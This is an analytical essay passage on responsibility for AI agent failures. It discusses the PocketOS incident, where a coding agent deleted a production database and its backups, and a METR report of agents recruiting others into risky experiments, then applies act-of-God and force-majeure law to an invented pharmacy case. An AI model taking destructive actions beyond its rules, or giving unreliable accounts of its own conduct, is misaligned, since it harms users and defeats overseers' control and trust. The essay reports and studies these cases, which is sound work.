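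| Only written instructions told the agent not to destroy things | Yes, as rules the agent broke | Cursor and PocketOS |

Crane pointed to most of these conditions. He blamed the deletion on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and argued that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". He said less about PocketOS's part. He wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, a fair criticism of Railway's warnings. But PocketOS had still left the token where an agent could find it and relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume.

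His title, however, gave the confession as much prominence as the deletion, and others followed. Live Science's headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, quotes it. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, noted that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model, but also attributed some of the agent's words to Crane. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the agent's "autonomous decision" as the cause. An AI system generated the entry's text, which does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry omits the token, the missing confirmation step and the design of the backups, so someone who read nothing else about the case would have no reason to question Railway or PocketOS.

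It is hard to know how much of this is due to the confession, since an AI deleting a database would have made a good headline anyway. Several journalists were also sceptical. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned that some of the details came from the chatbot itself, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the confession's tone to chatbots being obsequious. That seems likely, since other systems' answers also suited the question. Ash apologised at length when someone accused it, whereas the models that had to explain another system's mistakes mostly defended them.

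### Whether only infrastructure records should count

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) would exclude agents' confessions from the evidence. They call an agent's account of itself a "post-hoc mirage", because the same statistical process generates both the behaviour and the explanation, so the explanation cannot serve as an independent check. They want policymakers to treat as ground truth only the records that infrastructure captured at the time of the events.

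More broadly, they argue that when a company says its agent "complied" or "decided", it moves responsibility from the people who configured the agent to something that cannot bear it. They call this "responsibility laundering" and say it can happen whether or not anybody intends it. The phrase "autonomous decision" in the OECD entry fits this description well. Lasser-Chere and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and no experiments, and two of them work for Redpanda, which has developed infrastructure for keeping such records.

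An agent's explanation cannot corroborate itself, but it can still help an investigator decide where to look. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that explanations contain some information, though not enough to rely on in a single case. The PocketOS confession would have been a reasonable starting point for investigating why a guess about staging could destroy live data.

Chains of thought are more useful as evidence because they were written before the accusation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which cautions against reading too much into such text, describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a large group of interacting agents. Based on the agents' chains of thought, METR reported that some had recruited others into risky experiments. A list of tool calls might show that several agents did the same thing at the same time, but not that one had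 persuaded the others.

Infrastructure can also produce a misleading record. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent called Quinn that ran on a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When researchers asked Quinn about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answers broke off and the system recorded "An unknown error occurred". Quinn's chain of thought showed that it had already gathered the information and was about to summarise it. The researchers concluded from this pattern that the provider was cutting off the answers. The infrastructure's record alone would have shown only an unexplained technical fault.

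People are unreliable about their own reasons too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites 1977 work by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people why they had preferred one item to another. The participants gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had chosen. Courts still let witnesses explain themselves, but the other side can cross-examine them.

### Testing an agent instead of asking it

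Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool that allows something like cross-examination of software. It lets users ask what a decision-making program would have done if the facts had been different. In their example, a self-driving car detects another car signalling a right turn and enters a junction without the right of way. The other car goes straight on, and they collide.

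The self-driving car might have been reasonable, reckless or built to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. A reasonable car and one built to cause crashes could both explain that going ahead was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Two questions about other situations distinguish all three possibilities.

| Type of car | Could a different turn signal have made it stay put? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn? |
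|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes, to lure the other car in front of it |

The investigator starts from the car's log, which records the position and signal of each vehicle as the car perceived them, and changes one or more of the values. The tool translates the car's program into logical statements and proves what the program would do with the changed values. It can cover a range of situations at once, such as every position of the other car within half a metre. Judson and colleagues tested this on a simulated car and needed access to its program. The computation needed for these proofs grows quickly with the size of the program, so the method does not carry over directly to a large language model.

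Investigators can crudely test an agent's explanation by running the agent again in a copy of its environment, changing one condition and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 this way with a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

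Investigators cannot rely on a model's account of what it would have done if the facts had been different. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models were unreliable when asked what change to the facts would have changed their answer, and that telling them to predict their own behaviour first did not significantly help.

In the PocketOS case, an investigator could run the agent 100 times in a copy of the staging environment with the same faulty login details, then another 100 times with a rule that explicitly covered databases. If the agent deleted the volume in 30 runs of the first set and two of the second, the wording of the rule would look like a major cause, whatever the agent had confessed to. A single rerun would prove little, because a model can act differently each time. The investigator wouldn't need this experiment to assess the token's role, because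 Railway's software would have refused the deletion every time if the token had worked only for web domains.

Tests like these require the same model, instructions and tools that the agent had on the day of the accident. A provider may have since updated or withdrawn the model, as Young suspected with DeepSeek-R1, and a deployer that kept no copy of its settings could not recreate them. Investigators would then have to rely on the log and whatever the agent had written at the time.

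## Act of God and force majeure: what the law accepts as unavoidable

The pharmacy could accept that its log is accurate and still deny responsibility for the 28 wrong doses. It might argue that 200 requests a minute was a freak event, that the database could handle only 60, and that it could do nothing about either. Lawyers call this kind of defense "act of God" or "force majeure". In accident law, an act of God is a natural event that no reasonable foresight or precaution could have guarded against. Force majeure is an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing or paying. It comes up mainly in contracts and in countries with a civil code, such as France.

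Pleas of act of God and force majeure both require that the cause came from outside the defendant, that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, that reasonable care would not have avoided it, and that the defendant's own fault played no part. The party making the plea usually has to prove all four. In practice the requirements overlap, because someone who should have foreseen an event is usually also at fault for not preparing for it.

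### When a careful defendant needs an excuse

In most English accident claims, the injured person must prove negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. A defendant who took reasonable care wins without needing a special defence such as act of God. That defence matters mainly where liability is strict, meaning that a defendant can be liable despite taking reasonable care.

The best-known example of strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1868. Water from Rylands's new reservoir had flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Under the rule, anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The judges allowed few excuses, including the claimant's own fault and "perhaps" an act of God. Common carriers, which transported goods for anyone who would pay, had a similarly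 strict duty to deliver them safely. Many of the leading cases on act of God are therefore about reservoirs, ships and railways.

### A cause from outside

In *Nugent v Smith* (1876), Nugent had sent a mare by steamship from London to Aberdeen. The ship met rough weather, and the mare panicked, struggled and died of her injuries. The crew had not been negligent, and the Court of Appeal held that the carrier was not liable.

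Lord Justice James set out the test in that case. The carrier must show that natural causes alone produced the accident, without human intervention, and that no amount of foresight and care reasonably expected of it would have prevented the loss. Later judges have relied on this test, including one in a case about cargo on a barge, which is included in the CMI Database of maritime cases.

The weather plainly met this test, but the mare's panic fell under a separate rule. A carrier that is not at fault is not liable for damage that goods suffer because of some quality in their own nature, which lawyers call inherent vice. This rule does not support a deployer's argument that language models make mistakes by nature. The mare belonged to the person who was suing, whereas an agent is comparable to the carrier's ship and crew.

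French law has traditionally required a force majeure event to be external, unforeseeable and irresistible. An external event comes from outside the defendant and the people and things in the defendant's charge. A driver whose brakes fail cannot normally use force majeure as a defense against a person the car hits, since the fault was in the car. A company cannot normally rely on its own employees' mistakes.

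French courts have relaxed the requirement that the event be external in contract cases. In 2006 the country's highest civil court accepted the plea for a man who had agreed to build a machine and then fell fatally ill. His illness was hardly external to him, but he could not control it. Since 2016 the Civil Code has defined force majeure in contracts as an event beyond the debtor's control, no longer using the word "external". This seems to fit modern business better, because a company that rents its computers and software can call nearly everything it uses "external" but still controls which services it rents and on what terms.

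The European Court of Justice made a similar distinction for airlines in *Friederike Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008). Mrs Wallentin-Hermann had booked flights for her family from Vienna to Brindisi via Rome. Five minutes before departure, Alitalia told them it had cancelled the first flight. A check the previous day had found a complex defect in an engine turbine. The family reached Brindisi three hours and 40 minutes late, and she asked for €250 in compensation.

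Under EU rules, an airline that cancels a flight at short notice owes compensation unless it can prove that the cause was "extraordinary circumstances" that all reasonable measures could not have avoided. In a case about an Alitalia engine failure, which the airline probably had not expected, the court held that a technical problem counts as extraordinary only if its cause is not inherent in the normal running of an airline and is beyond the airline's actual control. Airlines routinely deal with faults because aircraft are complicated machines. The exceptions the court gave were hidden manufacturing defects that the maker or a public authority announces in aircraft already in service, and damage from sabotage or terrorism.

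The defect was therefore unlikely to excuse Alitalia, although the court left the final decision to the judges in Vienna. The court also held that the frequency of such faults does not determine whether they are inherent in an airline's business or come from outside it.

A person can also be an outside cause. In 1913 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories overseas, decided a case in which somebody had deliberately blocked a top-floor wash-basin and left the tap running. The water damaged a tenant's stock on a floor below. The council held that the occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act, because he had a reasonable water system and was not at fault himself. Lawyers call this the act of a stranger rather than an act of God, but it has the same effect.

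This defence is probably the closest match for an attack on an AI agent, such as an email with hidden instructions that make the agent send out customer data. The attacker is clearly an outsider. However, the building's occupier still had to take reasonable care, and a deployer that let its agent act on any email it received might not have done so.

### An event nobody could reasonably have expected

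Two cases about heavy rain had opposite results. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), the defendant owned a series of ornamental lakes, made by damming a natural stream. They had existed for many years without causing damage. On 18 June 1872, after exceptionally heavy rain, the lakes overflowed, their dams gave way, and the water swept away several county bridges.

In *Nichols v Marsland*, the jury found that nobody had been negligent in building or maintaining the lakes and that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated such a flood. It also found that she might have prevented the damage if she had anticipated it. Lord Justice Mellish held that this amounted to an act of God. The plea can therefore succeed if the defendant had no good reason to prepare for an event of that size, even if preparing might have prevented the damage.

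In the other case, the town corporation of Greenock, in Scotland, had turned the valley of a stream into a park. It buried the stream in a culvert, a covered channel, and raised the ground until the road became the lowest part of the surface. In August 1912, more than an hour of exceptionally heavy rain overwhelmed the culvert. Water ran down the road and toppled walls belonging to two railway companies. Lawyers usually cite the 1917 decision as *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway*, though the other company also had a claim, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*.

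The corporation pleaded *damnum fatale*, the Scottish equivalent of an act of God, and lost. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Finlay, held that anyone who replaces a natural channel must build something that can carry the water brought down "even by extraordinary rainfall". In his view, the corporation's own works, followed by heavy rain, caused the damage. Another judge, Lord Wrenbury, would have held the corporation liable even if the culvert had overflowed only after the damage. Its works had put water on the road that the old valley would have carried away safely.

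The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely. Both defendants had altered a stream, and both faced exceptional rain. But the judges in *Nichols* relied on a jury's finding that the flood was unforeseeable, while Greenock had removed a channel that would have carried the water. The Lords also had a stricter idea of what people should expect, under which a builder must plan for even some extraordinary floods.

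Arithmetic supports the stricter view. Suppose a flood of a certain size has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. A culvert in use for 40 years then has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, chance of meeting at least one such flood. An engineer who ignored that possibility would be taking a one-in-three risk, even though the flood would be a surprise on the day it came. What someone should foresee therefore depends partly on how long a structure will be in use or, for software, how many times it will run.

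### Nothing reasonable left to do

An event can have an external cause and still be avoidable. In *Nugent v Smith*, Lord Justice Mellish described an act of God as "irresistible", but for him it was enough that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss. Prevention did not have to be physically impossible, since a carrier could always have sent a bigger ship or waited for summer.

The European Court of Justice set a higher standard for airlines. An airline that proves extraordinary circumstances must also prove that it could not have avoided the cancellation even by using all its staff, equipment and money, short of "intolerable sacrifices". The court limited this to measures that were technically and economically viable for that airline at the time. Meeting the minimum legal maintenance rules does not by itself prove that an airline took all reasonable measures.

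The court read any exception to the rule narrowly because the rule exists to protect consumers and the compensation is a fixed sum that passengers are meant to receive quickly. A judge in an ordinary negligence case would not expect a company to spend everything short of an intolerable sacrifice. The point about minimum rules applies more easily to negligence, since English courts also treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof.

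Contracts often contain a milder version of this requirement, known as a reasonable endeavours proviso. Under it, a party can rely on a force majeure clause only if its reasonable efforts would not have overcome the event. The UK Supreme Court considered what efforts such a proviso requires in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024).

MUR, a shipowner, had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the US government imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which was likely to delay dollar payments. MUR stopped the shipments and relied on the force majeure clause. The clause's first requirement was an event outside a party's immediate control, according to *RTI v MUR Shipping*, a note on the case by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert, and to cover any resulting loss, but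 MUR refused.

Arbitrators found for RTI, the High Court for MUR and a majority of the Court of Appeal for RTI. The Supreme Court unanimously found for MUR. It held that reasonable endeavours are efforts to perform the contract as the parties wrote it. A party need not accept something different, even if it is nearly as good, unless the contract clearly requires this. The court reasoned that MUR had a right to be paid in dollars and should not lose it unless the contract clearly said so. It also wanted businesses to know their rights without having to argue over whether a substitute would have done as well.

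The Court of Appeal's view has some merit, since MUR would have received its money in full and lost nothing. But the Supreme Court's rule also limits the party relying on the clause, because it gives nobody a right to provide a substitute. Suppose the pharmacy had promised a care home to fill every prescription from live records, under a contract with a similar clause, and the database then failed. If the care home offered to accept prescriptions filled from yesterday's copy, the pharmacy could refuse and still rely on the clause. But if the pharmacy used the copy without asking, it would break its promise, however hard it had tried to get the medicines out on time.

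### The defendant's own part in the loss

Floods and storms often do harm only because somebody has put people or goods in their way. Nineteenth-century American courts disagreed about whether act of God was still a defence in such cases. In an Illinois case, *Lewis Wald v. Pittsburg, Cincinnati, Chicago and St. Louis R. R. Co* (1896), an unprecedented flood had swept away a passenger's baggage. The court accepted that such a flood is an act of God, but held that the defence fails if the carrier's earlier negligence brought the property into contact with it.

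The US Supreme Court had taken a more lenient view in *Railroad Company v. Reeves* (1869). It excused a carrier when an act of God was the immediate cause of the loss, even if the carrier's negligence was a remote cause. Once the carrier showed there had been a flood, the customer had to prove negligence.

The Illinois rule seems fairer when the carrier's mistake exposed the goods to a danger the carrier should have anticipated. The rule in *Reeves* makes more sense when only coincidence connects the mistake to the loss, as when a train leaves an hour late and meets a flood nobody could have expected. English shipping law is firmer about one kind of fault. In the case about cargo on a barge, the judge noted that a shipowner cannot plead an act of God if the loss occurred because the vessel was unfit for the voyage when it set out.

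English contract law goes further and can hold a party responsible for a sensible choice. When an event makes a contract impossible to perform, or radically different from what the parties agreed, the doctrine of frustration may end the contract automatically, even if it has no force majeure clause. A party cannot rely on an event it caused, which lawyers call self-induced frustration. The leading case is *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), usually called *The Super Servant Two* after a ship.

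Wijsmuller had agreed to carry Lauritzen's drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea on either of two specialised barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It intended to use *Super Servant Two*, but that barge sank in January 1981 while unloading another rig. Wijsmuller had already committed *Super Servant One* to other customers for the relevant period, so it told Lauritzen that it would use neither barge. The companies agreed on a slower method of transport, then went to court over who should pay the extra cost.

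Wijsmuller pleaded frustration and also relied on clause 17 of the contract, which allowed it to cancel for force majeure, acts of God, perils of the sea and similar events. Nobody had yet investigated why the barge sank, so the judges considered both possibilities.

| Wijsmuller's argument | If the barge sank without its negligence | If the barge sank through its negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration had ended the contract | Failed, because Wijsmuller chose to use the other barge elsewhere | Failed |
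| Clause 17 let it cancel | Succeeded | Failed |

The Court of Appeal rejected frustration in both situations. One of the requirements Lord Justice Bingham listed in *Lauritzen A/A v Wijsmuller BV* was that the event must not be due to the "act or election" of the party relying on it. The contract allowed Wijsmuller to carry the rig on either barge, so the sinking prevented it from doing so only because it also chose to keep *Super Servant One* for other customers.

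Lord Justice Bingham accepted that "perils of the sea" in clause 17 could, read alone, include a sinking that Wijsmuller had carelessly caused. But the clause also listed wars, strikes and the closure of canals, nearly all of them events that happen independently of a carrier. He concluded that the clause covered only events that Wijsmuller, its employees and its agents could not have prevented with reasonable care.

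The decision on frustration can have harsh results. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a commentary on the trial judge's decision, pointed out that a supplier that loses part of its stock may be unable to serve all its customers. Those it leaves out can claim compensation on the ground that it chose to leave them out, even though any other choice would have left out somebody else. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, written after the appeal, concluded that a business should have a well-drafted force majeure clause. Wijsmuller had one, which would have worked if the company had not been negligent.

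Courts treat a party's choices more leniently under force majeure clauses. In the *Vancouver Strikes* case of 1963, which the Supreme Court followed in *RTI*, companies that had hired ships could rely on a strike to excuse their delay, even though they could have avoided it by using an option in the contract. They were not obliged to use that option.

### The Buffalo Creek dam

Companies also use the phrase "act of God" outside court, where nobody has to prove its elements. On 26 February 1972, a dam holding back coal waste collapsed on the Middle Fork of Buffalo Creek in Logan County, West Virginia. According to MSHA, the US government's mine safety agency, the water destroyed or damaged 17 communities downstream in three hours. The flood killed 125 people, injured 1,000 and left 80 per cent of the valley's residents homeless, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *February 26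 1972 Coal Mining Dam Collapses in Buffalo Creek*.

A division of the Pittston Company owned the dam. Pittston's officials blamed the 3.7 inches of rain that had fallen over the previous three days and called the disaster "an act of God". The dam might well have lasted longer without the rain, but that much rain in three days is not obviously unforeseeable.

State and federal investigators found that the company's improperly built dams caused the flood. The governor's commission concluded in *The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (1973) that Pittston had shown "flagrant disregard" for the safety of people living near its waste dams. According to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia, officials from the US Geological Survey and the state's Department of Natural Resources had concluded before the flood that the dams might wash out, and residents had worried about them for years.

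On these findings, Pittston's argument failed on every element. The company had built the dam, officials had identified the danger, better construction would have reduced it, and the company's conduct was the main cause. But no court tested the argument at a full trial of the survivors' claims, because the survivors and bereaved families settled with Pittston for an average of $13,000 each after legal fees. The state settled its own claim in 1977. The inquiries could reject Pittston's account only because they looked at how the company had built the dam. A perfect record of that day's rainfall and water levels would have supported Pittston's account, since it would have shown heavy rain followed by a collapse.

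### Hidden defects and the history of a machine

An inevitable accident is one that reasonable care could not have prevented. The sudden failure of a well-maintained brake might be one. The category is wider than an act of God because the cause need not be natural. But in 1875 the Supreme Court of Illinois held in *Merchants' Despatch Co. v. Smith* that common carriers were liable even for inevitable accidents, unless the cause was an act of God or a public enemy.

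In a negligence claim, pleading inevitable accident adds little to a denial of negligence. The Bahamian appeal judges in *Granger v Murphy* quoted an earlier judge who preferred simply to ask whether the driver had been negligent. Still, the cases on this plea show what evidence a defendant needs when it blames a machine.

Owners have repeatedly lost because they proved only that a part had failed. In *Granger*, a driver whose brakes had failed hit a stationary car. The court was not satisfied that he was free of blame, and noted that he had not produced the broken part. In the Sri Lankan case *L. E. Cabral Appellant and R. A. Alberatne Respondent*, the defendant proved that a steering rod had come out of place but not how or why. He offered no evidence that anyone had ever serviced the vehicle and did not call the examiner who had inspected it after the accident. In *Merriman v Greenhills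 Foods Ltd* (1996), a driver was injured when a spring broke and his lorry swerved into a ditch. The Supreme Court of Ireland allowed his appeal because his employer had not shown that it had maintained the lorry properly.

The owners in *Henderson v. Henry E. Jenkins & Sons and Evans* (1969, usually cited by its 1970 report) had a much better case. Their lorry killed a man after a corroded brake fluid pipe burst and the brakes failed on a hill. Nobody could have seen the corrosion without removing the pipe from the lorry, which neither the manufacturer nor the government advised owners to do. The owners also had evidence of regular maintenance.

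The defendants in *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins and Sons* lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Lord Pearson explained that the burden of proving negligence stays with the injured party throughout the trial. But some facts, such as a brake failure caused by a corroded pipe, make negligence the natural inference. If the defendant's evidence does not displace that inference, the judge can find negligence.

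The owners proved how they normally maintained their lorries but gave no evidence of this lorry's history. Corrosion this severe was unusual, and something in the lorry's past might have explained it, such as a corrosive load or contact with salt water. If the owners knew or should have known of anything like that, ordinary inspections were not enough, and they should have removed the pipe to check it. The two dissenting judges thought the owners had done enough, and it does seem demanding to expect an owner to rule out events that nobody has specifically alleged. But only the owners were in a position to know where the lorry had been.

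Sometimes the manufacturer of a part is at fault. In Davie's case, decided in 1959 and described by Commercial Motor, a piece of metal flew off a tool and injured a worker who was using it correctly. The steel was too hard, which the manufacturer should have noticed but the employer could not have discovered by reasonable inspection. The employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and the House of Lords held that it was not liable. Ten years later, Parliament made employers liable to workers injured by equipment that was defective through someone else's carelessness.

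Shipping law can also make one party answer for another's work. Under one set of international rules for carrying cargo, a shipowner must use "due diligence" to make a ship fit for its voyage. In a case summarised in the CMI Database, the judges held a carrier liable for the carelessness of a fitter who worked for an outside contractor. A careful buyer's responsibility for a hidden fault that a supplier caused therefore depends on the kind of claim, and sometimes on whether a legislature has decided that the buyer is the better person to pay.

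### What carries over to software

Very little that goes wrong with an AI agent could be an act of God in the strict sense. People write the agent's instructions, set its limits and train its model, so a court applying the test from *Nugent v Smith* would find human intervention in nearly every failure. Exceptions might include lightning destroying a data centre or a flood cutting its power. Force majeure is more flexible, since many contracts cover failures at a supplier and some expressly mention computer outages.

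The requirement of reasonable care transfers more directly, and the pharmacy would have trouble meeting it. If its agent had queued the extra orders, it would have finished all 2,000 lookups in a little over 33 minutes at 60 a minute, assuming no more orders arrived. The last order, which came in after ten minutes, would have waited about 23 minutes. The pharmacy would need a good reason to use an outdated record rather than accept that delay.

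The pharmacy would also struggle to argue that the surge was unforeseeable. In the invented trail of earlier decisions, an engineer closed an alert on 19 May about requests exceeding the limit. A surge in June would therefore be closer to the Buffalo Creek flood, which officials had warned about, than to the flood in *Nichols v Marsland*. The reasoning in *Greenock* also applies, at least by analogy. If a pharmacist used to check every prescription against the current record and the pharmacy gave that job to an agent, it should have made sure the agent could cope with an unusually busy morning.

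*Wallentin-Hermann* offers a useful analogy for a model's mistakes, but only an analogy, because the court was interpreting a rule about cancelled flights. Companies that run agents know that models sometimes produce wrong answers, just as airlines know that engines fail, so dealing with those mistakes is a normal part of their work. A hidden defect in every copy of a model, which the developer later announces, is closer to the court's example of a manufacturing fault. How far a deployer can foresee a particular kind of mistake is a separate and harder question.

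*Henderson* is probably the most useful case in practice. A deployer might say that it followed the developer's advice, tested the agent regularly and could not have seen the defect. By analogy with the lorry, it should also be able to produce that particular agent's history, including earlier incidents, changes to its model and permissions, and any unusual work it had done, so a log covering only the day of the accident would not be enough.

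The comparison with hidden defects is imperfect. An engineer can cut open a brake pipe and find the corrosion, but nobody can yet reliably find the cause of a wrong answer inside a large language model. There may be no single faulty part to find, because a model that works as its developer intended can still give a wrong answer. A lorry owner may also have no reason to suspect corrosion in a particular pipe, whereas a deployer usually knows that its model makes some mistakes, even if it cannot tell which answers will be wrong. That makes it harder to call the danger hidden and gives the deployer more reason to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause.

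Software is also easier to test under extreme conditions than a dam or a culvert. The owner of a lake cannot create a record rainstorm to test a dam, but the pharmacy could have spent an afternoon sending 200 simulated requests a minute to a copy of its system and watching what the agent did. A court might reasonably expect more preparation from a company that could have run such a test.

The pharmacy's patients could not rely on the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which has an exception for acts of God. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), the House of Lords considered a burst water pipe that had left a gas main unsupported. Lord Bingham kept the rule and its exception, but confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous things that escape from one person's land and damage another's. In his view it does not cover personal injury. A claim in negligence would not require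 the pharmacy to plead an act of God. Lord Bingham also agreed with an earlier judge that Parliament, not the courts, should generally decide which risky activities carry strict liability. If legislators impose it for AI agents, the available defences will depend on the wording of the statute.

A force majeure clause normally affects only the parties to the contract. Such a clause in a pharmacy's agreement with its database company might excuse the company from paying compensation for an outage, but it would not take away a patient's right to sue the pharmacy, since the patient never agreed to it.

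It is unclear whether any court has ruled on either plea in a case involving an AI agent. The Air Canada chatbot case did not settle the question, because the airline did not argue that an outside event had made the error unavoidable. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, which would also have defeated a plea of act of God.

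## Telling a design choice from an environmental limit

A deployer that cannot plead an act of God can still make a more modest argument from its log. The pharmacy could point to the entry "rate limit reached, cached record used" and reason like this:

1. The log shows that a constraint applied to the agent.
2. The constraint caused the harm.
3. The deployer did not control the constraint.
4. So the deployer is not responsible.

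A log can prove, almost by itself, that the constraint existed. Software wrote the pharmacy's entry 1,400 times as the events happened, so there is little reason to doubt it.

The log can also provide much of the evidence that the limit caused the harm. If it included the doses, an investigator could trace all 28 wrong ones to orders filled from the copy. But the limit explains only why the agent didn't get a live record. The agent still filled the order because a separate rule required it to use the copy. A log entry that puts both facts on one line makes them look like a single event.

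The log usually contains no evidence of whether a limit was under someone's control. When a web service refuses a request because it has received too many, it normally returns code 429, whether the limit reflects the server's capacity, a contract or a number someone entered on a settings page.

Even if a deployer, such as a pharmacy, proves that it had no control over the limit, it could still be responsible for what its agent did on reaching it. Similarly, the doctrine of self-induced frustration in English contract law holds a party responsible for its own choices after an outside event.

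### Four questions about a constraint

An environmental limit is a condition that constrained the agent and that the party invoking it could not reasonably have changed or prepared for. A design choice is a condition that a developer or deployer set, or left in place, when it could have done otherwise. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Who could have changed the condition?
- What would the change have cost?
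- What did those people know at the time?
- Who chose how the agent would respond to the condition?

Whether a condition is a design choice or an environmental limit depends on whether the party in question could have changed it. If a database company caps every customer at 60 lookups a minute, the cap may be a design choice for the company and an environmental limit for a pharmacy that uses the database.

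The test has to include how much someone would have had to give up to avoid the failure, or everyone would fail it. The pharmacy could have avoided all of its agent's failures by not having an agent. If that counted as "could have done otherwise", no limit would count as environmental.

Knowledge matters because people can't weigh a danger they had no way to discover, though they may be at fault for not looking. An agent whose request is refused can usually wait, try again, ask a person, use another source or stop. Somebody chose one of these responses in the code or instructions, or chose to let the model decide.

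### The pharmacy's limit

We can answer most of these questions from the invented trail of the pharmacy's earlier decisions. The head of IT set the limit at 60 lookups a minute because the database company charges more above that, so the pharmacy could have raised it by paying more. If the company charges an extra £300 a month for 200 lookups a minute, the change would have cost £3,600 a year.

Making orders wait for live records would have been even cheaper, since it would have added nothing to the pharmacy's bills. It would have delayed an order by at most 23 minutes.

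The pharmacy also knew a good deal. An engineer had closed an alert about excess requests three weeks earlier. The operations manager had thought the copy risky enough to need a waiver with an end date. Anyone there could have compared two days' records and found that about 2% of prescriptions changed overnight.

The operations manager also chose the agent's response, by allowing it to use the copy, though that permission had run out before the accident.

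On these facts, both the limit and the use of the copy were design choices. Using the copy looks like the worse choice, because stopping it would have prevented all 28 wrong doses even with the limit still at 60.

Without the audit trail, an investigator would have to work harder, but could still find the higher limit on the database company's price list and the rule about the copy in the agent's code. Even if 60 was a default that nobody had ever looked at, the pharmacy left it in place. It could, however, claim ignorance somewhat more plausibly, at least until the alert on 19 May.

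### Learned Hand's comparison

Whether £3,600 was a reasonable price depends on how much harm it would have prevented. The American judge Learned Hand set out a way to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge carrying flour had broken loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted its ropes, then hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time to save it. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

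He wrote the comparison in algebra. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to expect an attendant on board during the working hours of daylight, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose the pharmacy has such a surge once a year and each wrong dose costs £5,000 on average, counting treatment, lost earnings and pain. The expected loss is 28 × £5,000, or £140,000 a year, against £3,600 for the higher limit. Even if the surge came only once in 30 years, the expected loss would be about £4,700 a year, so the higher limit would still be worth buying.

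The result depends heavily on the figures. If most of the wrong doses were harmless and the average cost was £100, the expected loss would be £2,800, and the pharmacy would have an excuse under the formula for not paying £3,600. It would probably still have no excuse for using the copy, because waiting was such a small burden. A court or investigator therefore has to compare every available precaution, not only the expensive one the deployer mentions.

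The figures are also hard to find. After an accident, people tend to overestimate how likely it was, and a log of earlier surges is one of the few ways to correct this. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden of care was the only factor judges could ever put a number on, and that often they could not do even that. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of avoiding it, but they rarely write the comparison as a formula.

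A deeper objection is that the formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. The pharmacy saves the £3,600, while the patients suffer the £140,000 harm. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face serious danger to save someone else money will not accept that a precaution was too expensive merely because it cost slightly more than the expected injuries. The formula also doesn't settle which party should have acted. The database company might have been able to allow short bursts above 60 for much less than £3,600.

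### When the limit would be environmental

Changing the facts a little at a time shows how much it takes to turn the pharmacy's limit into a real excuse.

| Changed fact | What the pharmacy could still have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The database company sells nobody more than 60 lookups a minute | Make orders wait | The limit is environmental, but using the copy is a design choice |
| A rival company offers 200 a minute, for £200,000 a year | Make orders wait | The same, since the price exceeds the £140,000 expected loss |
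| The medicines are urgent, so waiting is dangerous too | Have pharmacists check the riskiest orders first | Depends on how many pharmacists it had and whether it had planned for this |
| The pharmacy pays for 200 a minute, but a fault at the database company returns yesterday's records stamped with the current time | Nothing reasonable | Environmental for the pharmacy |

The urgent medicines case shows that a design choice can be a good one. If a delay would have seriously harmed 50 patients and the copy harmed 28, using the copy was the better of two bad options. The pharmacy would still have to explain why it had only those two options, but it might have a convincing reason.

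The fault at the database company is the only case in the table that clears the pharmacy completely. The pharmacy couldn't have corrected the records, and checking each one with the prescribing doctor would have defeated the purpose of having a database. It had no warning, and the agent met no refusal to respond to. All 2,000 orders would come from old records, so 40 patients would get the wrong dose.

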